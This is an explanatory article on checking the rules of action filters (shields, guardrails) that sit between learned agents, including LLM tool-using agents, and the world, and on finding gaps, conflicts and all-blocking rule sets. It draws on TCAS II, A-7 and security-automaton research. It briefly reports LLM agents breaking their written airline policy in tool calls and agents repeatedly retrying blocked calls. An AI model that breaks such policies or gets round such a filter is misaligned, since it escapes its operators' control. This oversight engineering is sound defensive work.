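# Checking rule-based action filters for learned agents: missing cases, conflicting rules and open-ended inputs

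## What an action filter is, and what it means for its rules to be complete and free of conflict

An action filter is a component between a learned agent and the world it acts in. Each time the agent proposes an action, the filter applies a fixed set of rules and allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. The agent may be a drone or valve controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), or a language model that can call tools to do things like issue a refund, change a booking or send an email. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the filter a shield, while people who build language-model agents tend to call it a guardrail or gate.

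The filter is only as good as its rules, and rule sets commonly have two faults. Some situations fall under no rule. In others the rules conflict, either because two of them give opposite answers or because together they leave the agent no permitted action. A program can search for these faults by examining the rules alone, without running the agent, and for many kinds of rule, a search that finds no fault proves that there is none. The search doesn't show whether the rules are the right ones, which is much harder to establish.

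### Why the filter stands outside the agent

Developers also train agents to avoid unsafe actions, but training does not guarantee that they will. A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions to learn what they lead to, so it may well take harmful ones during training. Penalizing unsafe actions makes them rarer but does not rule them out, even after training, when the agent simply takes the action it rates best. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in the *Communications of the ACM*, makes this case, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes a similar one for language models. Fine-tuning and human feedback lower the chance of an unsafe action, but the model's output remains probabilistic, so no amount of such training supports the claim that the agent will never do a particular thing.

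A language model can often break a policy it has been given in its prompt. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, reports a test in which a model with 26 billion parameters had an airline's written policy in its prompt and served simulated customers from a public benchmark. Of the 353 tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy as encoded in the paper. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger but older model, did worse, at 86.9%. The 66.3% falls to 36.8% on a more permissive reading of the clause about asking the customer for confirmation, so much of the measured misbehaviour depends on how one interprets the policy.

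Because an action filter sits outside the agent, one can rely on it without trusting the agent's internal workings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) stressed this when they brought the shield into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their guarantee depends only on the learner's inputs and outputs, so it still holds if the network is retrained or replaced. The filter is also small enough to analyse, with a few dozen rules compared with the network's billions of weights. But it must check every action. Yu and colleagues connect their design to complete mediation, an old computer security principle that requires a system to check every access. If an agent has even one unfiltered route to the refund system, the filter offers practically no protection.

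### From raw input to verdict

Rules need definite values to test, but the raw input an agent receives is often unstructured, such as an email, a photograph or a page of tool output. A labelling step, which may be an ordinary program or another model, turns the raw input into a typed event, which is a record with named fields, each with a declared range of values. The rules are applied only to the typed event and produce a verdict, normally allow or refuse.

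raw input → labelling step → typed event → rules → verdict

Suppose a customer writes that a 30-euro kettle arrived cracked and that she posted it back on Monday, and the agent proposes to call the refund tool. The refund amount comes from the arguments of the call, and the session's records show whether she has proved her identity. The information that she returned the kettle may have to come from her message, unless the warehouse has already logged the parcel. The typed event might then contain these values: amount small, yes; customer verified, no; item returned, yes. The filter's verdict depends only on these values, so other details, such as the crack or her tone, don't affect it.

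Real systems use richer records. In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a typed event has eight fields (actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool) with values from finite lists. The sensitivity of data, for instance, is public or confidential. Some fields are filled directly from the agent's execution trace. For the others, a small language model reads the text and is instructed to enter "unknown" where the text does not determine the value. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which builds shields from procedural manuals such as a company's rules for booking travel, uses a language model called the labeler for the same job. Earlier work by Alshiekh and colleagues performed this step without a language model, using an "observer function" that maps each state of the environment to a label. Their model of the environment's behaviour uses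 those labels in place of the full states.

Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantees begin after parsing. The same typed event always gets the same verdict, but if the labelling step recorded a false fact, the verdict is based on that fact.

### The filter as an automaton

Many rules depend on what has already happened. In the travel manual that Anand and colleagues use as their running example, the agent may not book a train or a flight until it has checked the distance for that route. The filter therefore needs a memory, usually in the form of an automaton, a machine with a set of states and a fixed table of moves between them. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, present the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues as a Mealy machine, an automaton whose output depends on its current state and input. The shield takes an observation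 of the environment as input and outputs a set of actions from which the agent may choose.

For a filter made of rules, the parts are these:

- Q is a finite set of filter states, with a starting state q₀. A state is what the filter remembers.
- A is the set of actions the agent can propose, arguments included, so that a refund of 20 euros and one of 2,000 are different actions. X(q) is the set of situations that can arise while the filter is in state q. A typed event is a pair e = (x, a) of a situation and a proposed action, and E(q) is the set of all such pairs in state q.
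- δ is the transition function. It takes the current state, the event and the labelled result of the action, and gives the next state.
- R is a finite set of rules. A rule r = (φ, d) pairs a condition φ on the state and the event with a verdict d, allow or refuse.

A state is reachable if some run of the filtered agent leads to it from q₀. Refused actions never run, so a state that the agent could enter only through a refused action is not reachable.

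Now take a state q and an event e, collect the verdicts of all rules whose conditions hold there, and call this set D(q, e). It can be empty, and then the event is a gap. It can contain both allow and refuse, and then the event is a conflict. Otherwise it contains exactly one verdict, V(q, e), and the filter has an answer. The actions that the filter permits in situation x are

P(q, x) = { a ∈ A : V(q, (x, a)) = allow }.

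In pre-shielding, the filter gives this set to the agent before the agent chooses. In post-shielding, the agent chooses first, and the filter intervenes only if the choice is outside the set. The rules can have the same faults in both cases.

Four properties follow, each of which has to hold in every reachable state q:

- Complete: D(q, e) ≠ ∅ for every e in E(q).
- Conflict-free: D(q, e) ≠ {allow, refuse} for every e in E(q).
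- Non-blocking: P(q, x) ≠ ∅ for every x in X(q).
- Faithful: V(q, e) = I(q, e) for every e in E(q), where I(q, e) is the verdict that the authors of the policy intended.

Nguyen and colleagues define conflict in nearly the same way but pair by pair and without states. Two rules conflict if they carry opposite verdicts and at least one event satisfies both conditions, and any such event, together with the two rules, is a witness of the conflict. (Some rule languages rank their rules so that one of the two wins; the definition here assumes no ranking.)

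The original definition of a shield, by Alshiekh and colleagues, requires complete transition and output functions. A complete function has exactly one value for every input, so gaps and conflicts hardly come up. A list of rules can have both, so we must show that it covers every input and never contradicts itself before we can treat it as a function.

Even a shield is not automatically non-blocking, because a Mealy machine can output the empty set. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid empty outputs by computing the permitted actions as the solution of a game against the environment. This works only if the requirements are realizable, meaning that some strategy can satisfy them whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing a shield is impossible where no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

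Faithfulness differs from the other properties because the function I is not written down anywhere. If it were written in a form that a program could evaluate, it could be used as the filter. The only sources for it are a document in ordinary language and the people who wrote that document. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate the manual into formulas while another writes test traces and labels them compliant or not. They revise until the formulas and labels agree or they reach a limit on rounds. They describe agreement as some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but not proof that the formulas capture every requirement.

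### Eight refund events

This example illustrates the definitions and is small enough to check by hand. A shop's agent has a refund tool, and the typed event has three yes/no fields: whether the amount is small, whether the customer is verified and whether the item has been returned. The shop writes three rules.

- Rule 1: allow if the amount is small and the customer is verified.
- Rule 2: refuse if the customer is not verified.
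- Rule 3: allow if the customer has returned the item.

Each looks sensible alone. Three yes/no fields make 2³ = 8 typed events.

| Amount small | Customer verified | Item returned | Rules that apply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 (allow), 3 (allow) | allow |
| yes | yes | no | 1 (allow) | allow |
| yes | no | yes | 2 (refuse), 3 (allow) | conflict |
| yes | no | no | 2 (refuse) | refuse |
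| no | yes | yes | 3 (allow) | allow |
| no | yes | no | none | gap |
| no | no | yes | 2 (refuse), 3 (allow) | conflict |
| no | no | no | 2 (refuse) | refuse |

The rules conflict on two events, both involving a customer who has returned the item but has not verified her identity. The woman with the kettle is one of these cases. The only gap is the large refund to a verified customer who has returned nothing. Two rules apply to the first event, which is harmless because they agree.

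The rules are easy to repair, but it is hard to justify one repair over another. Narrowing rule 3 to "returned and verified" refuses the kettle refund until the customer identifies herself, while narrowing rule 2 to "not verified and not returned" pays her at once. Either change removes both conflicts. The gap needs a fourth rule, which could either allow or refuse the refund. Each of the three troubled events can be settled in two ways, so there are 2³ = 8 possible outcomes. All eight give a complete and conflict-free filter, but at most one is what the shop wanted. Quite possibly, nobody at the shop had thought about large refunds without a return, so it had no particular preference. The check is still useful then, because it identifies the exact case that someone has to decide.

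Knowing that a filter is complete and free of conflict tells us little about its policy. If we swap "allow" and "refuse" in every rule of any of the eight repaired filters, it remains complete and free of conflict, because the definitions depend only on whether a verdict exists and whether two verdicts differ, not on which verdict it is. For example, the filter with rule 3 narrowed and the gap closed by a refusal pays verified customers who want a small sum or have returned the item, but after the swap it pays everyone who has not shown any identification.

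The choice of fields matters as much as the choice of rules. Suppose the labelling step may also answer "unknown", as in VEPA, and the three rules are unchanged, each applying only when a field has the exact value it names. There are now 3³ = 27 events, of which three are conflicts and ten are gaps. Most of the new gaps involve a customer whose verification status is unknown, because neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies to her. Worse, if such a customer has returned the item, rule 3 allows the refund and no other rule blocks it, so a check for conflicts does not flag the case.

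### A filter that blocks everything

In an extended version of the example, the agent has a second tool, which verifies the customer's identity, and the filter has two states. The filter starts in a state where the customer is not verified and enters the other when the verification tool reports success. Rules 1 and 2 still apply to the refund tool, as does rule 3 in its narrowed form, "allow if returned and verified". A new rule forbids any tool call before the customer is verified, and many written policies contain some form of this rule.

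Verification is itself a tool call. In the initial state, the new rule refuses the verification tool as well as refunds of any size, so the filter never leaves that state. Every event in that state gets a verdict and no two rules disagree, so the filter is complete and conflict-free by the definitions. No rule covers a large refund to a verified customer, but that event can no longer occur because no customer will ever be verified. The permitted set is empty in every situation the agent will meet.

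Yu and colleagues found this fault when they had a language model extract rules from a written policy. The clause about authenticating the user before any action became a rule that blocked all tools for unauthenticated users, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that step. If the shop in the refund example had also written "the verification tool is always allowed", the new rule would have contradicted it, and the check for conflicts would have reported the pair.

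The harm done by an empty permitted set depends on the agent. A customer-service agent stalls, but a drone in flight cannot, because hovering and drifting are also actions. Designers of shields therefore define a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the system leaves the region where the shield can guarantee its safety. The non-blocking check is also easy to pass. If the agent can always hand the customer over to a person, every filter that permits this action is non-blocking, even one that forbids everything else. A permitted action also does not help an agent that fails to find it. Anand and colleagues report that agents that met only refusals could keep trying blocked calls and fail to finish the task, so their shield also names a call that would move the task forward.

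### Default verdicts

Most engineers would fill the gap in the refund table with a default verdict of refusing when no rule applies, rather than with one of the fourth rules above. A default makes any rule set complete, because it puts a verdict into D(q, e) exactly when D(q, e) would otherwise be empty. It cannot create a conflict, because it never applies alongside another rule.

This gain is purely formal, because a filter can be complete, conflict-free and non-blocking without being faithful. For example, a filter with no rules and the default "allow" is complete and conflict-free, but it permits every action. It is also non-blocking as long as the agent has some action to propose.

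Refusing by default is the more cautious choice and often the better one, but a refusal can still be wrong. The large refund without a return might be for a verified customer whose parcel never arrived, so she has nothing to send back. Refusing her is a policy decision that nobody consciously made. It therefore makes sense to search for gaps with the default switched off. The search then lists the cases to which the default would apply, and the rule writers can review them and object.

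VEPA, the system built by Nguyen and colleagues, tracks this boundary explicitly. When none of its active rules applies, it abstains and passes the event to a fallback, which in their tests was a language model acting as judge. They exclude the fallback's decisions from the guarantee. VEPA learns its rules as it runs and activates a rule only once enough evidence supports it. By the last round of tests on three benchmarks, the active rules decided roughly 80, 89 and 88% of new events, and the rest went to the fallback.

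### What the solvers do

A table can list eight events, but thirty yes/no fields give more than a billion, and a single field for an amount in cents or a recipient's name can make the number of possible events infinite. The checks therefore use solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, strings and other data, such as "the amount is at most 50".

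To look for a conflict between rules 2 and 3, we use the solver to search for an event that meets both conditions, an unverified customer and a returned item. It returns an example, such as a small refund to an unverified customer who has returned the item. To look for a gap, we search for an event that fails the conditions of all three rules, and the only one is the large refund to a verified customer with no return. If the solver determines that a formula has no solution, that result is a proof covering every event, including those nobody thought of. Anand and colleagues use the SMT solver Z3 for their constraints on tool arguments and point out that it finds suitable values without trying every possible one. A solution can also be a sequence of events. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to search for inconsistencies between a formal model of a tool environment and a set of compliance checks, and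 each conflict is returned as a concrete trace of bounded length.

Checking whether a filter's rules are complete can be hard even with a solver. A firewall, which accepts or discards each packet that arrives at a private network, is the same kind of filter, and Elmallah and Gouda proved in *Hardness of Firewall Analysis* that deciding whether a firewall's rules are complete is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every rule set, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Solvers still work in practice because people seldom write the hardest rule sets.

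Conflicts often take less work to find than gaps. If every condition is a list of field tests joined by "and", as in VEPA, the rules can be compared two at a time. Two conditions overlap unless they require incompatible values for the same field. A hundred rules make at most 4,950 pairs. Finding a gap requires considering all the rules together, because an event is a gap only if no rule matches it.

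## The 1990s: checking state-machine requirements for missing and conflicting cases

Engineers were checking rules for gaps and conflicts long before anyone put a filter around a learned agent. Their rules specified what the software of an aircraft or a reactor should do next, and could fill hundreds of pages of tables. Some of the checking was automated by 1968. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, mention DETRAN, a program from that year that translated decision tables into Fortran or Cobol and checked each table for missing and overlapping cases. In the 1990s two groups extended these checks to large state machines. Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson worked on a collision-avoidance system for airliners, while Constance Heitmeyer's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on the flight software of a Navy aircraft, the A-7.

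### Two tests for every state

A requirements specification of this kind has nearly the same form as the filter automaton described above. Each transition out of a state has a condition on the current situation. When an input event arrives, the machine may take any transition out of its current state whose condition holds. The transitions correspond to the filter's rules, except that each leads to a next state instead of giving a verdict of allow or refuse.

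Heimdahl and Leveson published their method in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 1996. Czerny and Heimdahl restate its two tests in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*. For one state and one input event, let g₁, …, gₙ be the conditions on the transitions out of that state.

- Completeness: g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ is always true, so whatever the situation, the machine can take at least one transition. (The sign ∨ means "or". A formula that is always true is a tautology.)
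- Consistency: gᵢ ∧ gⱼ is never true for two different transitions i and j, so the machine can take at most one. (The sign ∧ means "and".)

The first test checks that every combination of current state and input has at least one next state, and the second checks that it has at most one. A specification passes both tests exactly when the next state is a function of the current state and the input, defined for every combination.

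The functional view also reduces the work of checking. A large specification consists of many small machines running in parallel, and the number of combined states is the product of their sizes. Twenty machines with four states each have about 10¹² combined states but only 80 individual states. If each machine's next state is a function of the situation, then so is the next state of the whole system, because it is the list of the machines' next states. This holds as long as the machines don't depend on each other's new values in a circle, a condition that is easy to check. An analyst can therefore examine the 80 states one at a time without listing the combinations.

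This shortcut is slightly stricter than necessary. The definitions for a filter concern only reachable states, but the two tests cover every situation that can be described, including those the system can never enter. A specification that passes is safe in both senses, but one that fails may do so only because of states the system can't reach.

### The collision-avoidance specification

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, monitors the airspace around an aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. It is required on commercial aircraft carrying 30 or more passengers through US airspace. The full specification of version 6.04A was a little over 400 pages long. It was written in RSML (Requirements State Machine Language), which presents each condition as a table. Each column is a list of facts joined by "and", and the condition holds if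 at least one column holds. A row may refer to a macro, which is another such table, so some conditions involve several levels of nested tables.

According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, the RSML checker covered large portions of this specification and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. One error involved the system's sensitivity level, which sets how much airspace around the aircraft it protects. In early versions of the specification, some transitions let the system either raise or lower that level under identical conditions, so two teams could have followed the specification and built systems that changed the level in opposite directions.

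Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, found the same fault with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach from its starting point. They translated part of an early TCAS II specification into the model checker's input language. Their partial model had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ states, of which at least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ were reachable. Since no program can visit that many states one by one, the model checker handled whole sets of states at a time, each represented by a formula. It took about six and a half minutes to report the conflicting transitions, and it confirmed that a later version of the specification no longer had them. For many pairs of transitions, it did not need to explore any states because their conditions could not both be true, which is what Heimdahl and Leveson's method relies on.

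Exploring states did reveal a contradiction that the two tests would have passed. The pilot sees both an advisory, such as "climb", and a target rate of climb or descent. Chan and colleagues checked whether the advisory and the target rate always agree, and the model checker produced a three-step counterexample. The system first advises a descent, then a faster one, and then reverses to "climb", while the target rate is still a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. As far as they knew, nobody had noticed this before. Two outputs can contradict each other even if each has exactly one value at every moment, so a program can check that they agree only if someone has written that down as a requirement.

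### Tables for a naval aircraft

Heitmeyer's group worked with SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a notation that dates from the late-1970s requirements document for the A-7. An SCR condition table gives the value of one output. Each row is for a mode (a named state of the system, or a group of them), each column is for a value the output can take, and each cell holds the condition under which the output takes that value in that mode.

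The running example is a reactor that injects coolant when water pressure drops, unless an operator has overridden the injection. In the mode "too low", the table turns injection on if the override is false and off if it is true. The two checks apply to that row alone. Coverage requires the "or" of its cells to be always true, and Disjointness requires the "and" of any two cells to be always false. The row passes both checks. If a typist had entered "overridden" in both cells, it would fail both, because the table would turn injection both on and off when the override is true and specify neither when it is false.

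Because each row is a separate small problem, the tool can also point to the row at fault and list the missing cases.

Heitmeyer and Labaw (1993), in *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications*, described early versions of the checks and tried them in two experiments on a revised requirements document for the A-7's flight program, which had about 16,000 lines of assembly code. A team of computer scientists from the laboratory and a team of the engineers who maintained the program had already reviewed the document carefully. The 1996 article reports the same two experiments with a more thorough tool.

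In the first experiment the tool checked 36 condition tables with a total of 98 rows. It reported 19 errors, of which 17, spread over 11 tables, were real. All 17 were missing cases. Nine came from a single variable with three possible values, for which the tables gave the behaviour for only two. Three more arose because an older document had divided steering into three phases and the revised one into four, and nobody had updated some of the tables. Heitmeyer and colleagues convincingly explain why the reviewers had caught the overlaps but not the gaps. A reader can see an overlap in the table itself, but to see a gap she also has to know every value the variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or missing.

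The second experiment covered the three tables that govern changes of mode. They had 48 modes and 700 rows, and the tool found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the table for weapons modes. In one of the other three, the same event could take the navigation system from its inertial mode into either of two others. This happens when the Doppler radar comes up at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees while a few other conditions hold, a combination that a reviewer would be unlikely to find by chance. Heitmeyer and colleagues concede that a few of the 57 overlaps are probably harmless, because some of the events may be impossible.

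The tool did not check SCR's mode tables for gaps because a default makes them complete by construction. The tables list only the events that change the mode, and if none of them occurs, the mode stays as it was. A default verdict completes a filter in the same way. But if an engineer forgets a transition, the tool can't distinguish the omission from a deliberate decision to leave the mode unchanged.

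All the checks together took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time. Reviewers certifying the shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada did the same kind of checking by hand, on documents weighing 40 kilograms. David Parnas, an originator of the tabular approach, complained that the routine checks used up energy the reviewers needed for difficult safety questions.

### False alarms

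Two of the 19 reports in the first experiment were wrong because the tool lacked a fact about how the settings of two input devices combine. Czerny and Heimdahl call such reports spurious errors and attribute them to what the analysis leaves out. Larger specifications can produce so many spurious errors that the real ones are hard to find.

Suppose one transition requires x − y > 1200 and another requires x ≤ 1200 + y. The second condition is the opposite of the first, so exactly one of them holds for any numbers x and y. A checker that works only with yes/no variables does no arithmetic, so it represents the two comparisons as unrelated variables, p and q. It reports a conflict where p and q are both true and a gap where both are false, although neither combination can occur.

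Dropping the link between p and q adds impossible combinations but never removes a possible one. If the checker finds no fault, there is therefore none among the possible combinations. A fault it does report may occur only in an impossible combination, so it still needs checking.

Czerny and Heimdahl distinguish four sources of spurious errors. The first and simplest is a pair of comparisons like the one above. The second is a chain of three or more comparisons. For example, i > j, j > k and i − k < 0 cannot all hold, although any two of them can. A checker that includes a procedure for linear arithmetic avoids both kinds of error. The third source is nonlinear expressions, such as comparisons of z² with x/y. These are harder, and Czerny and Heimdahl's theorem prover could settle only some of them. The fourth is a fact about the system or its surroundings that is missing from the model. A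 person has to supply it, because a better theorem prover could not deduce it.

They met the last kind in TCAS II, when they compared two transitions out of the state for nearby traffic. One downgrades the other aircraft to ordinary traffic and the other declares it a threat, so an overlap would be serious. The yes/no checker, which represents formulas as binary decision diagrams (a compact kind of graph), reported over four million potential conflicts. They assumed that most were spurious and looked for a missing fact. They found that an input variable and a small state machine both record whether the other aircraft is reporting its altitude. When the input is true, the machine must be in its "yes" state, but the model treated the two as independent. They added this fact, switched on some simple arithmetic reasoning and ran the check again. It found no conflicts, which showed that the two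 conditions exclude each other.

The theorem prover, PVS, can do arithmetic, but it did no better on its own. The researchers stopped it after it had run for more than a day on the original conditions. With the missing fact added, it finished the proof in 44.87 seconds.

In another group of fourteen pairs of conditions, five passed within seconds. For the other nine, the yes/no checker reported between 4 and 403 conflicts, and PVS reduced these to between 1 and 46. Manual inspection seemed to confirm the remaining conflicts. The analysts then learned from the specification's maintainers that, in their reading of RSML, a transition out of a higher-level state takes precedence over one out of a lower-level state. On that reading, none of the pairs conflicts. The checker had compared the conditions correctly but under the wrong convention for ranking them. People who write rules for filters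 often rely on similar conventions without stating them.

### Why proving completeness is harder

The two tests can take very different amounts of computation, even though they look similar. One checks that an "or" is always true, and the other checks that an "and" is never true. Suppose each condition is an "or" of several alternatives, each alternative is an "and" of tests on single fields, each field has finitely many values, and any combination of values can occur. RSML's tables have this form if each row tests one such field.

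We check whether two conditions overlap by comparing each alternative of one with each alternative of the other, field by field. As with VEPA's rules, two alternatives overlap unless they require incompatible values for the same field. With k alternatives in one condition, m in the other and n fields, this takes at most k × m × n comparisons of value sets. The time is therefore polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

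Completeness does not break up in this way, because an event is a gap only if it escapes every alternative of every rule, and the value that escapes one may be caught by another. Take three yes/no fields a, b and c, and these rules:

- Rule 1 applies if a and b are both no.
- Rule 2 applies if a is yes and c is no.
- Rule 3 applies if b and c are both yes.

To find a gap, we might try a = yes, which rule 1 does not cover. To stay outside rule 2 as well, c must be yes, and then to stay outside rule 3, b must be no. The event with a = yes, b = no and c = yes is therefore a gap. This search takes only a few steps with three rules, but with hundreds it may have to try and undo a great many choices.

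Finding a gap means solving the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), where ¬ means "not" and each bracket is true when a particular rule does not apply. Any formula of this shape can be turned into a set of rules in the same way, and the rules have a gap exactly when the formula has a solution. Finding such solutions is the standard hard problem in computer science, and SAT solvers are built for it. Proving that the rules have no gap is therefore coNP-complete. A gap is quick to confirm once found, but a fast method for proving that there is none would give a fast method for a large family of other problems. Elmallah and Gouda's hardness result for firewalls reflects the same difficulty.

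Heitmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that checking for a tautology can take exponential time in the worst case, but this hardly mattered in the A-7 experiments. They expected the division into rows to keep each problem small. Checking the condition tables for both gaps and overlaps took 30 seconds. Checking the mode tables for overlaps alone took 170 seconds because there was more to compare. The tool examined 4,319 pairs of rows and could dismiss more than half of them as trivial. The pairs had 5.7 entries to compare on average and never more than 18.

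The overlap test's advantage also depends on the fields being independent and the conditions being simple. If the fields are linked, as the two altitude-reporting variables were, the field-by-field test can report an event that cannot happen. If the conditions are arbitrary formulas, we first have to rewrite them as an "or" of "ands", which can produce a huge number of alternatives. Czerny and Heimdahl found expressions with thousands or even millions. Finding an overlap between such conditions can be as hard as finding a gap.

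### Requirements that refer to earlier steps

Tabular requirements are still in use, and commercial tools now check them. Simulink, the MathWorks modelling software that many control engineers use, has a Requirements Table in which each row pairs a precondition with a postcondition. As of its 2022 release, Simulink could check these tables for completeness and consistency only if the requirements did not constrain behaviour over time. In *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, Menghi, Balai and colleagues aimed to remove that restriction with THEANO, a tool that translates a table into a formula for the SMT solver Z3.

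Their illustration is a toy speed controller with three requirements:

- If the throttle is positive, the new speed is the previous speed plus the throttle value.
- If the previous speed was 160, the new speed is below 160.
- If the throttle is negative, the new speed is below the previous speed.

The gap is that no requirement applies when the throttle is zero and the previous speed was not 160. The conflict appears on the second step of a run that starts at a speed of 140 with the throttle held at 20. On the first step, the first requirement brings the speed to 160. On the next, it requires a speed of 180, while the second requirement requires a speed below 160.

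The old mutual-exclusion test doesn't quite fit such tables, because two preconditions can hold together without conflict if some output satisfies both postconditions. For example, one may require the output to be 1 and the other may require it to be at least 1. When a requirement allows several outputs, the system may also be able to avoid a later contradiction by choosing a suitable one. Menghi and colleagues therefore define consistency over whole runs. A table is consistent if, for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs satisfies all the requirements at every step. Completeness stays closer to the original test, requiring that at every step of every run, each output fall under at least one requirement whose precondition holds.

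They prove that neither property is decidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every table. The proof for completeness takes any polynomial equation A = 0 with whole-number coefficients and builds a table with the single requirement "if A ≠ 0, then y = 0". The table has a gap exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide this for all equations, a result known since 1970. The proof for consistency uses the requirement "always, A = 0". Neither table refers to an earlier step, so the undecidability comes from unrestricted multiplication of whole numbers and would arise even without memory. With memory, a fault may also lie thousands of steps into a run.

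THEANO offers eight translations, based on three independent choices. The formula can describe runs of any length or only the first b steps. It can store the times of the steps in an array or represent them with a function that the solver chooses. The steps can be equally spaced in time or not.

Because no public examples were available, Menghi and colleagues built their own test set from four small base tables, one for each combination of complete or incomplete and consistent or inconsistent. In two of them, a counter can rise by one at each step until it reaches a threshold, which conflicts with another requirement that it stay below that threshold. They used 40 thresholds, from 50 to 2,000, to produce 160 tables, and gave the solver two hours for each check.

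| What is true of the table | Translations for runs of any length | Translations limited to b steps, with b large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | proved | proved |
| Incomplete | no answer | gap found |
| Consistent | no answer | no answer |
| Inconsistent | no answer | conflict found |

The first column of results is useful only for proving completeness. The second is more useful, but it depends on b. Any gap or conflict found within b steps is real, but a search that finds nothing within those steps is a proof only if b is large enough. Menghi and colleagues leave the question of how to tell when it is to future work. None of the translations could confirm that a consistent table was consistent, so, given the design of the test set, half of the 160 tables have no answer on consistency.

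The form of the two formulas partly explains the difference. To show that a table is incomplete, the solver has to find only one run with one uncovered step. To show that it is inconsistent, the solver has to find a sequence of inputs for which every possible sequence of outputs fails. Solvers handle "there is a run" well, but "there are inputs such that for all outputs" is much harder for them. The benchmark is artificial, with only three requirements per table, so we cannot tell from the results how the tool would do on a specification like the A-7's.

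A controller or filter that has to act as events arrive needs requirements that are realizable, which is a stronger property than consistency in this sense. The definition of consistency allows the outputs to depend on the whole sequence of inputs, including inputs that have yet to come. A table can therefore pass because suitable outputs exist for every complete input sequence, even if no system that has to answer step by step could reliably choose them.

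## From 2000: enforceable policies and solver checks for access rules

A system that has to answer step by step cannot enforce every policy, even if the policy is consistent. From 2000 on, computer security researchers worked out which policies such a system can enforce. Engineers in the 1990s had searched for conflicting rules, but people who write rules for firewalls and cloud services let a fixed precedence decide between them. Every request then gets one verdict, but the conflict may go unnoticed. Newer tools use solvers to find the faults that this hides.

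### Stopping a program at the first violation

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program run and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls belong to this class, and so do most access controls in operating systems. He described the policies with security automata. A security automaton consists of:

- a countable set Q of states, with a subset Q₀ of initial states;
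- a countable set I of input symbols, which represent the steps the program can take;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a symbol and gives a set of next states, possibly empty.

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and keeps the set of states the automaton could be in, starting with Q₀. Before each step of the program, it applies δ to every state in the set and collects the results in a new set. If the new set is empty, the monitor terminates the program; otherwise, the program takes its step.

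One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read" and another for "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. A program that reads a file and then tries to send a message is therefore stopped before the message is sent.

Gaps and conflicts can't arise in this format, because a missing transition means refusal. Several automata also combine easily, because the monitor stops the program as soon as any of them rejects a step. The remaining danger is that a policy blocks too much. Schneider points out that a stricter policy always enforces a weaker one too, and that the strictest policy allows no runs at all.

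Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The monitor checks a single run, using only the steps taken so far. If those steps violate the policy, it has to stop the program, even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might end before taking that step. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never react to it. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

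Suppose a customer pays for a service. An automaton can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting. "Every payment leads to service" is not a safety property, because the service could still come later, however long the customer has waited.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot guarantee that no user waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it cannot stop time. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

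### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it could do more than halt the program. They compared two kinds of automaton that both have a countable set Q of states, an initial state and a set A of actions, but differ in their transition functions.

- Truncation automaton: δ : Q × A → Q ∪ {halt}. It accepts the program's next action and moves to a new state, or it halts the program.
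- Edit automaton: δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}). It moves to a new state and either inserts an action of its own, leaving the program's action waiting, or outputs nothing (·) and discards the program's action.

An edit automaton can do everything a truncation automaton can. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and then discarding the original, and it halts a program by discarding every action from then on.

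Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. The actions a sound monitor lets through always obey the policy, and a transparent monitor leaves a run that already obeys the policy unchanged, or at least equivalent.

An edit automaton can enforce the policy that any run containing an action must eventually include an audit, but a truncation automaton cannot. When the program attempts its first action, a truncation automaton must either accept the action or halt the program. If it accepts, the program may never perform the audit, so the monitor is not sound. If it halts the program, it may cut off a valid run whose next step was the audit, so it is not transparent. An edit automaton stores the actions and reports to the program that they have succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases the stored actions followed by the audit. If the program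 never performs the audit, the monitor releases nothing, and the policy allows an empty run.

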